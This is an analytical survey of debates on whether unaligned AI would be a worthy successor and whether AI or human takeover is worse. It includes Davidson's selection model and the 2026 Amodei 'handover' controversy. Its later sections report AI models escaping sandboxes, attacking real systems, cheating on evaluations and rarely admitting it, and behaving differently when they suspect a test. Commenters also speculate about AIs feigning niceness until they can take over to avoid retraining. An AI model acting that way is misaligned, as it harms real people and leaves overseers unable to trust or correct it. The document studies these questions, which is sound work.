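Christiano asked in 2018 whether people should be happy for some unaligned AIs to inherit the universe. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI's future is worth 10, a good successor's future must be worth at least 9. The essay *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, written in part with GPT models at a 2023 research programme, returns to his question.

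Many people feel that humans should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. Christiano thinks this comes from picturing AIs as children. He argues that it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies, maximising something like profit. Such a future might have moral value, but nobody should assume it does.

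Christiano distinguishes between being a moral patient and having good preferences, which are easy to confuse. An AI is a moral patient if it matters morally how people treat it, for instance because it can suffer. It has good preferences if the world is better when it gets what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to use the universe for things of little value. He thinks an AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because it will shape everything else according to what it wants.

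Companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, and a PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than humans do. Anyone who objected to giving it power would then look like a monster. Christiano accepts that people could also make the opposite mistake and mistreat AIs that deserve sympathy, since they have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better.

His argument that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule. He would be uncomfortable with Earth harming people who live around another star for its own gain, much as he would be with one country doing that to another. If aligning AI is hard, the relationship between humans and an unaligned AI may be similar, as humans have the power only because they got here first.

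In a stranger version, which Christiano calls completely insane, a civilisation simulates the evolution of life until a slightly less advanced civilisation appears, then gives it control of the real world. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction with its own AI, each would give up its own world but receive another. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would do the same for others. The simulators can't be sure that they aren't in such a test themselves, so they have a selfish reason to hand over control.

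One critic replied that a simulated civilisation has to be smaller than the one simulating it, so the simulators would often have to predict what the simulated people would do without running them. Given how little anyone knows about alien evolution, that might be as hard as alignment. Another reader said that an AI worth handing the universe to is an aligned one. This disagreement is partly about terms, because Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and an AI could ignore its operators and still want good things.

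Christiano guessed in 2018 that what unaligned AIs did on their own terms would make up for about 25% of the value humans lost by failing at alignment, though he thought more reflection might take the figure down to 0% or above 90%. If an aligned future is worth 10 points, an unaligned one would be worth about 2.5. Preventing a 20% risk of AI takeover would then gain 1.5 points, instead of the 2 it would gain if an unaligned future were worth nothing, which is not a large change. But an unaligned future could also have negative value. One commenter pointed out that if aliens would otherwise settle the same galaxies and live well there, an expanding AI that produced nothing of value would be worse than humanity destroying itself in a nuclear war, because the AI would also take the galaxies the aliens would have settled.

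Christiano thinks people should keep trying to build an aligned AI even if an unaligned one would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can keep thinking and can still hand over to a different kind of AI later if they decide that would be better. Giving control to an unaligned AI cannot be undone. He therefore treats a good successor as a Plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

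### Whether a utilitarian should prefer human control

In a 2024 forum post on the moral value of unaligned AIs, Matthew Barnett saw no clear reason to expect them to produce less welfare than humans would. This challenges the assumption that human control is more valuable than AI control. AIs that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, which makes this kind of extinction very different from one caused by an asteroid strike.

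Barnett argues that consciousness might arise in sophisticated AIs whatever their goals, since it has arguably evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. An AI might get real satisfaction from a paperclip, as a person can from an expensive watch. AIs also learn from human writing, so they would probably pick up human moral concepts even if they didn't share human preferences.

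Most humans are not utilitarians. They spend their money mainly on themselves and their families, raise animals to eat, and want wild places to stay wild even where animals suffer there. They are also having fewer children. AIs might be less attached to nature and more interested in multiplying, which would suit a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment is uncertain and plausibly close to neutral for a utilitarian, but he doesn't conclude that AI rule would be better.

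Greenblatt replied that Barnett was wrong about where most future value will come from. Greenblatt expects that most computing power in the far future won't go towards ordinary production, and that most of the value will come from whoever deliberately tries to create it. If 10% of people wanted to use vast amounts of computation to create good lives while everyone else competed for status, the 10% could buy most of the computation cheaply, because the status-seekers might prefer land on Earth or the prettiest stars. If AIs didn't care about good lives, there would be no such minority among them. Even if two groups both tried to create good experiences, each could find the other's results a hundred times less valuable than its own.

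Barnett answered that an AI's selfish pleasure counts for as much as pleasure created out of altruism. Greenblatt agreed in principle but thought that selfish beings would create far fewer others to enjoy it. He guessed that a future controlled by other humans would be 5 to 20 times less valuable than one run entirely according to the values he would hold after long reflection, and that a future controlled by unaligned AIs would be 20 to 100 times less valuable. Comparing the low ends of the two ranges, and then the high ends, makes human control four or five times as valuable as AI control, close to what Christiano's 25% implies. But this estimate is for humans in general. Under a single dictator, the 10% of people who want to use the stars well would have no control unless the dictator happened to be one of them.

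In a simple model proposed by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI that serves all human values equally gives Shah's a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI with values drawn at random from the million gives them an average weight of one in a million. People who know that some humans share their values should therefore be reluctant to replace human values with a random draw.

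Barnett answered that every new generation of humans is another draw of values. Utilitarianism barely existed a thousand years ago, and today's utilitarians don't treat new births as a disaster. Shah said that future humans would share far more of his background than AIs would, so their values would probably be closer to his. He also suspected that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. AIs may lack these, because current training methods adjust an AI from outside instead of letting it feel the reward or penalty. Barnett countered that utilitarianism seems more common among autistic people, who supposedly feel less of others' emotions. Shah thought that applying a pattern among humans to AIs was worse than relying on intuition.

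Barnett and Greenblatt never settled their disagreement, but late in the exchange Barnett explained what he meant by an unaligned AI. He expected ordinary commercial training to produce AIs that resemble employees, who don't share all their employer's preferences but are still mostly docile and fit into society. Such AIs might come to run most of the economy through trade and competition, but they seem unlikely to seize power by force. An AI that has taken over has shown that it is not docile, and its values may be unusual in other ways too. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for a gradual transfer of influence to AIs than for the takeover that Greenblatt describes.

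One commenter also made the option-value argument here, saying that a utilitarian should still want alignment because humans could later decide to let AIs spread if that turned out to be best. Barnett thought this favoured human judgement without justification. To clarify the disagreement, Greenblatt noted that keeping options open is valuable only if those in control would make reasonable choices. After a human takeover, an aligned AI would keep open only the options its ruler was willing to consider.

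### Handing over power by choice

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that executives at other AI companies were objecting to the idea, apparently widespread among Anthropic's staff, that people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Three days earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

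NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of a reply in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

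On this view, rule by AI and rule by a dictator are wrong for the same reason, and good results make neither acceptable. Christiano, by contrast, judges whether an AI is a good successor by how good its future would be. Someone who accepts Amodei's argument could agree that a particular AI would do wonderful things with the universe and still refuse to give it control. The argument doesn't settle whether rule by AI or by a dictator would be worse if one of them happened anyway.

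Amodei also distinguished governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes this line as increasingly difficult for the industry to draw. In February, Amodei had told The New York Times that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits the distinction if he meant tasks like surgery. His late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to humans is harder to reconcile with it, although predicting this doesn't mean he recommended it.

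He accused some rival chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). None of the leaders defended handing government to AI. They have said less about how much work people can delegate to AI before the difference between doing jobs and governing stops mattering. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei said "we may want limits" on AIs building their successors, but did not say where the limits should be.

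## The values of an AI or a person that seizes power

By Greenblatt's figures, human control is worth four or five times as much as control by unaligned AIs, but those figures are for humans in general. A person or an AI that seizes control of the world is unlikely to be typical. In January 2025, Davidson therefore compared the kinds of people and AIs that would take over. The result depends on how good the values of people and AIs are on average, and how far below that average the values of those who seize power fall.

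### Why AIs might be nicer than people

Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors survive and have children, so evolution left humans with a strong tendency to be selfish when they can get away with it. People also continue to benefit from selfishness during their lives, because others can't read their thoughts or watch them constantly.

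Developers have much more control over an AI than over a person. The AI first learns from a vast amount of human writing, including malicious writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. In one form, people rate the AI's answers and favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also monitor what the AI does and, to some extent, what it thinks. Davidson found the AIs of the time humble, cooperative and kind, and thinks no human has ever been rewarded so much for good behaviour.

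Future training may do less to give AIs good values. Internet text is running out, so developers increasingly train AIs on tasks such as games, programming and AI research, where a program checks the result. This training favours drives like making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with such drives might fill the galaxy with worthless activity. Davidson still expects these AIs to retain some kindness from their training, and so to waste large parts of the future but create a lot of value in the rest.

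An AI for counselling or teaching would probably get plenty of training in kindness, while one for logistics or research would probably get only a little. This is a problem for the argument, because an intelligence explosion would depend on the AIs that do AI research. Davidson suggests training coding AIs in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how the AIs treat them. This might make an AI less likely to seize power, and a better ruler if it did.

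### Selecting for those who would take over

Davidson draws two bell curves to show the effect of selection, one for human values and one for AI values. The AI curve has a better average but is wider, because nobody knows what future AIs will care about. A line across both curves marks how bad a person's or an AI's values must be before they seize power.

As a hypothetical example, suppose human values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while AI values have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If all those scoring below −1, and no others, would seize power, that would be 16% of humans and 23% of AIs. The humans in this group would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.2. AIs have better values on average in this example, but their values vary more, so a larger share of them have very bad values.

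Davidson then says that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they ultimately want, so the line is not quite the right way to think about it. Someone with excellent goals would also have a use for the world's resources. One reader of the post noted that an AI that truly disliked suffering would have a reason to take over. Willingness to seize power is therefore a separate trait that may be only loosely connected to bad values.

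If both traits follow bell curves, the average values of those who seize power are

μ − ρσλ, where λ = φ(*t*) / (1 − Φ(*t*)).

Here μ is the group's average value score, σ is its standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between bad values and willingness to seize power. People seize power if their willingness is more than *t* standard deviations above the average. φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and 1 − Φ(*t*) is the share of the group above *t*. Their ratio, λ, is the average willingness of the people above *t*. If the most willing 5% seize power, *t* is 1.645 and λ is 2.06.

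Suppose the correlation is 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for AIs. The humans who seize power then average 0 − 0.7 × 1 × 2.06, or about −1.4. The AIs average 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 × 2.06, or about −0.7, so human takeover is now worse than AI takeover.

| Who seizes power | Humans' average | AIs' average | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | Humans |
| Those with values below −1 | −1.5 | −2.2 | AIs |
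| Most willing 5%; correlation 0.7 for humans, 0.3 for AIs | −1.4 | −0.7 | Humans |
| Most willing 5%; correlation 0.7 for both | −1.4 | −2.4 | AIs |
| Most willing 5%; correlation 0.3 for both | −0.6 | −0.7 | AIs, barely |

If the correlation between willingness to seize power and bad values is 0.7 in humans, AIs that seize power have worse values than people who do once the correlation in AIs exceeds about 0.47. The case for fearing human takeover more than AI takeover therefore requires willingness to seize power to be a much stronger sign of bad values in a person than in an AI.

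Davidson gives reasons to think that seizing power is weaker evidence of bad values in an AI than in a person. An AI that takes over clearly lacks corrigibility, the disposition to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. This suggests that its training in good values also went less well, but the two could fail separately. Some researchers think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable AI, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the AI off. If they are right, developers might make an AI kind but fail to make it accept shutdown. In humans, the same traits may lead to both bad values and seizing power. Davidson expects a person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person would be more willing to push others aside partly because they cared less about them.

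Humans are also more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful, and to blunder when they make or face threats. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. At least one reader found these reasons sound but thought they suggested, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

### Whether AI goals would be alien

The AI curve is wide because AIs might want something bizarre. Davidson doubts that they will, arguing that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so AIs will probably pursue goals that people recognise and mostly approve of. Human values might also change in strange ways as people learn more, so the risk exists under human control too.

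A commenter on Davidson's post replied that this ignores much of the history of machine learning. Reinforcement learning often produces a goal that earned reward in training but differs from the one the trainers wanted. In a well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter pointed out that the example supports a different claim, since the system failed to learn what its trainers wanted but still learned an ordinary human concept they could understand. The first commenter accepted this point, but expected goals to become harder to describe in human terms as systems grow more complex. They admitted having no strong evidence for this.

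Attempts to explain what happens inside neural networks give some evidence about whether humans would recognise an AI's goals. Researchers sometimes describe what one part of a network does, then replace it with a simple module that does what they described. The second commenter said this tends not to work, which suggests that human concepts miss a lot of what the network is doing. But even if AI goals turn out to be recognisable, they may not be good, since a goal like filling the galaxy with rulers would also be easy to understand.

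Another commenter raised the more damaging objection that many goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A capable AI whose goals were entirely different from those its developers intended would therefore behave perfectly until it could take over, to avoid being retrained, and its long record of kindness would be almost no evidence of what it would do with power. The commenter thinks any AI capable of taking over probably has close to random goals, so learning that one had taken over would hardly change the estimate of how bad its goals were.

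In another part of the thread, someone compared Claude, Anthropic's AI, to an alien that has learned to be nice because people would otherwise kill it. A second person replied that, if this were true, Claude should become much less nice once convinced that it had taken control of the world, and asked whether there was any evidence of that. The first person conceded that the Claude of the time would probably keep playing the nice character. The second person said that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that role. This seems right, but no AI has ever ruled the world, so nobody has seen how one behaves in the situation that matters most here.

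### Takeover as a sign that alignment was hard

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. He expected alignment to become harder as developers relied more on rewarding results. Davidson agreed that difficulty affects the chance of an AI takeover, but asked whether it also affects how bad a takeover would be, which was the subject of his post. Hubinger said it affects both, because it determines how bad an AI's values are likely to be and whether they lead it to take over.

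The selection calculation can include the difficulty of alignment. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, AIs take over 5% of the time and score −0.7 on average, as above. If it is hard, they take over half the time and score −2. Ten out of eleven AI takeovers then happen where alignment is hard, and the average over all of them is (0.05 × −0.7 + 0.5 × −2) / 0.55, or about −1.9. That is worse than the −1.4 for humans, so AIs again rank below humans. These numbers are also invented, but the effect is general. Anyone who supposes that an AI takeover has happened should also suppose that alignment was probably harder than expected. Davidson's curves include this effect only if the average used for AIs allows for it.

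Someone deciding whether to work on alignment may need a different average. One commenter said the comparison should be between worlds where people barely fail to align AI and worlds where they barely succeed, since more work could change those outcomes. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values. In the example, if extra work helps only when alignment is easy, the takeovers it prevents score −0.7, while the average takeover scores −1.9.

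One participant doubted that reinforcement learning would make much difference. This person thought an AI's values depend far more on its training data than on any built-in tendency of neural networks, so developers who control the data can control the values. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether that remains true for AIs trained mostly on results.

### Temptation

AIs may look kind because they have had little to gain from being unkind. One commenter argued that humans act less kindly than they talk, and that AI agents with similar opportunities and incentives would behave much as humans do. But the commenter thought concern for reputation might make AIs from large companies behave better, just as chain restaurants often treat customers better than individual owners do because they have more reputation to lose.

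Davidson considered this difference massive, because one AI's bad behaviour reflects on millions of copies and on the company that makes them. It is also much easier to record and check what an AI thinks and does than to do so for a human. The commenter doubted that anyone could detect selfishness in an AI far smarter than its overseers. Davidson asked why developers couldn't work up to that gradually, starting with AIs at about human level.

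These replies explain why an AI might behave well while people can still punish it or its maker. Nobody can do that after a takeover, so what matters then is whether years of behaving well have led the AI to care about it, as they might in a person who has been honest for so long that they no longer think of cheating.

In one experiment using economic games, GPT-3.5, an older language model, cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other, compared with 37% for human players. One person who had collected results from such experiments guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western human, and that most other models were about as altruistic as humans or slightly less so. But the models could not earn or lose money, and had no use for it.

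### How AI systems behaved in 2026

AI agents now face a kind of temptation when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and thezvi, an outside reader of its safety report, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

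The older Mythos 5 had done real harm during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

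Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had originally attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In the recreated versions, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

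An AI that ignores the limits of its task to get it done is not very corrigible, but it might still have good values. If it also attacks people who it can tell are real, its concern for others is failing in the same situations as its respect for limits. The correlation for AI in the selection formula might then be higher than 0.3, which would weaken the case for ranking human takeover as worse. Järviniemi and colleagues' results don't show how much higher.

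Cheating on tests is common too. In July, Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that the UK institute had run five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five had cheated. Some looked up answers online and others attacked systems unrelated to the task. More capable models didn't cheat more, so the institute thinks cheating depends more on training than on capability. When asked, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute does not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

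The motive in such cases seems to be finishing the task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident an earlier model, Mythos Preview, misbehaved to complete the user's task and had no unrelated hidden goal. In one case a user had forgotten to give it a tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead. Its internal activity at that moment included a pattern that researchers associate with guilt, but it went ahead. This is close to what Davidson predicted for AIs that train mostly on automated tasks. These examples show little malice or personal ambition, but there is also little reason to expect a drive to finish tasks to produce a good future.

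Serious incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real outside systems and nothing else as severe. In all four, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The search left out the UK exercise. Most of the transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to do anything similar, since only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the low count offers limited reassurance. An AI in a position to take over would have far more opportunity than Claude had in any of these transcripts.

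### Whether the models were behaving for the test

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company measured this. One AI examined the model's internal activity during each conversation of an automated audit, and another judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

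A small experiment suggests that the model behaves better when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the publicly available version of the same model on a task built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

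OpenAI found the opposite with its own models. Its *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the success rate across six models was 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test. It also reports that models that correctly guessed the test's purpose respected the warnings 61% of the time, compared with 23% for models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately.

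A model that detects it is being tested can therefore look better or worse than it is, depending on what it infers the testers want. We can't tell from the 2026 results whether AI values are better than human ones on average. But if the other invented numbers stay the same, Davidson's conclusion doesn't depend on AI values being better. The AI average could fall from 0.5 to about −0.2, slightly below the human average, before AI takeover became the worse of the two.

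The claim that people can watch AIs more closely than they can watch each other is also becoming less secure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let overseers catch an AI doing something wrong. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

### Which people would seize power

The human side of the comparison has had less scrutiny. Davidson gives no measurement of how strongly willingness to seize power correlates with bad values, and 0.7 would be an unusually strong correlation between two personality traits. But if the AIs that take over average −0.7, human takeover is worse even with a weaker human correlation, as long as it is above about 0.36.

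Tougher selection can also make up for a weak correlation. If the person who took over were the most willing in a million, λ would be about 5, and a correlation of 0.3 would put that person's values at −1.5. In practice, few people will get the chance, perhaps a few dozen executives, officials, officers and engineers with access to the most advanced AI. Picking the most willing of twenty people is roughly like picking from the top 5%. The candidates would also have come through years of promotions or elections, which reward ambition but also an ability to get along with others.

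How people get hold of the AI also affects what values they are likely to have. A commenter on Davidson's post described AI companies that are too cautious to let their AIs do AI research but fail to protect the files that contain them. In that case, the people most likely to end up with superintelligence are those able and willing to break into a large company or a government. The commenter expected the typical result to be worse than the typical AI takeover. If the files are secure, the people in control are likely to be better, but the AIs that take over are still those willing to scheme against humans.

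People in the thread also disagreed about whether even a terrible person would want other people around. One side argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that takes over has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. The other side answered that this is untested, because no human has ever had the power to do without other people. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed their cooperation. A ruler who could replace anyone with an AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first side replied that almost everything people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether to be loved or feared. The other side predicted that AIs would satisfy those wants just as well.

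Davidson notes that people with dark traits often treat others badly because they gain from it, and that a ruler with secure power and endless wealth has less to gain. But such a ruler also risks less by mistreating people, because obedient superintelligent AIs could replace the soldiers, officials and workers that past dictators needed.

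## What one ruler would do with the future

Some people think it would matter little which person took over the world, because a superintelligent adviser could work out what is worth doing and any ruler would eventually listen. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), but found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it. If the view is right, a human takeover would do much less damage to the long-run future, although people alive at the time might still suffer.

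### Whether any ruler would come to pursue the good

Nate Soares expected that some small group would have to use powerful AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he answered people who thought no small group should have so much control. He wanted the group to remove the danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He argued that locking in today's values would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs, and that it shouldn't matter who is in the group if it does its job correctly.

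Coherent extrapolated volition is a process in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then acts on that. Soares guessed that applying it to him alone would give nearly the same result as applying it to all of humanity, perhaps because a wiser Soares would choose to consult everyone else.

A critic replied that moral views agree about familiar cases but diverge on unfamiliar ones, and that there is no neutral way to extend them. A defender of Soares expected many disagreements to disappear with reflection, since some rest on false beliefs. The defender expected others to matter little, since people who want different lives can live them. The critic answered that even choosing how people should reflect expresses somebody's values. Under a single ruler, the ruler would make that choice.

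Soares's argument also applies only to people who want to give the decision away. He expected people competent enough to save the world to want this, whereas Davidson expects people who seize power to be self-obsessed. Someone who took over to rule for life would be doing what Soares warned against, so his argument gives no reason to expect a good future from them.

The broader view is true only if a ruler discovers what is good and also wants to act on it. Many people want particular good things, such as less poverty, but fewer want to do whatever is best, even if that means dropping their present cause for a better one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ruler needs this second motive.

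AI could help a great deal in discovering what a ruler would value after long reflection. It could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, and simulate how the ruler's views would develop over millions of years of thought. But the ruler would have to ask for this help, and politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Even an open-minded person might ignore the answer. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after endless ethical reflection, they would conclude they should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

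A sole ruler would also face fewer of the outside pressures that change people's morals. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Women and enslaved people won rights partly by protesting, organising and persuading others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this cannot work for everyone, since chickens can't protest and a company could design digital minds that never complain. If a ruler's machines did all the work and fighting, humans couldn't put much pressure on anyone either.

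Whether reflection leads people to the same moral views depends partly on the nature of morality. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a ruler who reflects is more likely to find the truth, but the truth may be so strange that few people would want to follow it. On one view, believing something is wrong automatically makes people less willing to do it. A ruler then has a reason to avoid learning what is right, like someone who avoids being lectured about charity. On the other view, moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, so a ruler could know exactly what is right and not care about doing it.

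Anti-realists think there are no such truths. In the simplest version, a better outcome is one that you prefer, so a ruler who gets what they want has succeeded by their own standard, though probably not by yours. In a more careful version, a better outcome is one that you would prefer after ideal reflection. But people would have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their starting point. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for different people's choices to lead to the same view. Even two people who decided to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

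This objection is strongest if small moral differences can remove most of the future's value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. Someone who thinks a free, happy and peaceful society achieves most of the possible value might be satisfied with any ruler who dislikes suffering and lets people live as they choose.

How human takeover compares with AI takeover also depends partly on who would agree after enough reflection. If humans would mostly agree with one another but AIs would not agree with them, as is commonly thought, almost any reflective human ruler would be far better than a misaligned AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this pattern is less likely than either hardly anyone agreeing or many humans, AIs and aliens agreeing. Human nature is too vague to guide everyone to one narrow target. If something did, it would probably be the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences,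 and either could persuade an AI too.

In both alternatives, the gap between the two takeovers shrinks but does not necessarily disappear. In Rohin Shah's illustrative numbers, a random human ruler has a one in a thousand chance of sharing your values, and a random AI has a one in a million chance. If a future under any other values is worth nothing, the human's future has an expected value of 0.1 points out of 100, and the AI's has 0.0001. The human's future is a thousand times better, but both lose at least 99.9% of the possible value.

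### What a ruler would spend the wealth on

Extreme wealth might make a ruler generous even without moral discovery. People soon have all the food, comfort and luxury they want, but they can nearly always do more good for others. A ruler who controlled galaxies could satisfy every personal want with a tiny share of them, and might use the rest to help others even if their wish to do good were weak.

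Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most resources will go to the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, but these may be selfish too. A ruler might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or keep wanting to collect more galaxies or build more shrines to themselves.

Billionaires' giving is some evidence of how great wealth affects people. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of those earnings. If a ruler used 6% of the universe in the best possible way and wasted the rest, the future would score about 6 points out of 100, assuming that value grows in proportion to resources. But billionaires are an imperfect guide, because some intend to give more later, and many would have to sell shares to give the money away and could lose control of a company by doing so.

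A large group might fund moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons but few would pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, models this. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he would benefit from its relief whoever paid, so people like him might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

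In the model, each person's satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 5 × 10⁻¹²*g*.

Here *x* is what the person spends on basic goods for themselves, and *y* is what they spend on private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves. The last term, *g*, is the total that everyone spends on something they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people.

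Suppose one ruler owns all $100 trillion. Each extra dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 to the ruler's utility, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so the ruler spends nothing on the shared good. After *x* dollars of spending on basic goods, another dollar adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* is 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on private projects.

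Dividing the money equally gives each person $10,000. If they all act separately, they face the same choice as the ruler. Each spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on private projects, so the shared good still gets nothing.

Now suppose they agree that everyone will contribute the same amount. Each dollar a person gives is matched by everyone else, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good and adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to that person's satisfaction. This is twice what a private project would add. Basic goods are now worth buying only until 1/(2√*x*) falls to 0.05, which happens at $100. Each person spends the other $9,900 on the shared good, for a total of $99 trillion. Everyone's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505, even though they barely care about the shared good.

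The agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people take part, because each of them values private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²). If they valued private projects only a thousand times as much, just over a thousand people would be enough. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. Twelve people ruling together would need a ratio below 12. A sole ruler would support the shared good only if they valued it more than private projects, and would then give it nearly everything. The outcome therefore depends on that one person's priorities, while a large group that cooperates can support the shared good even if each member cares about it only a little.

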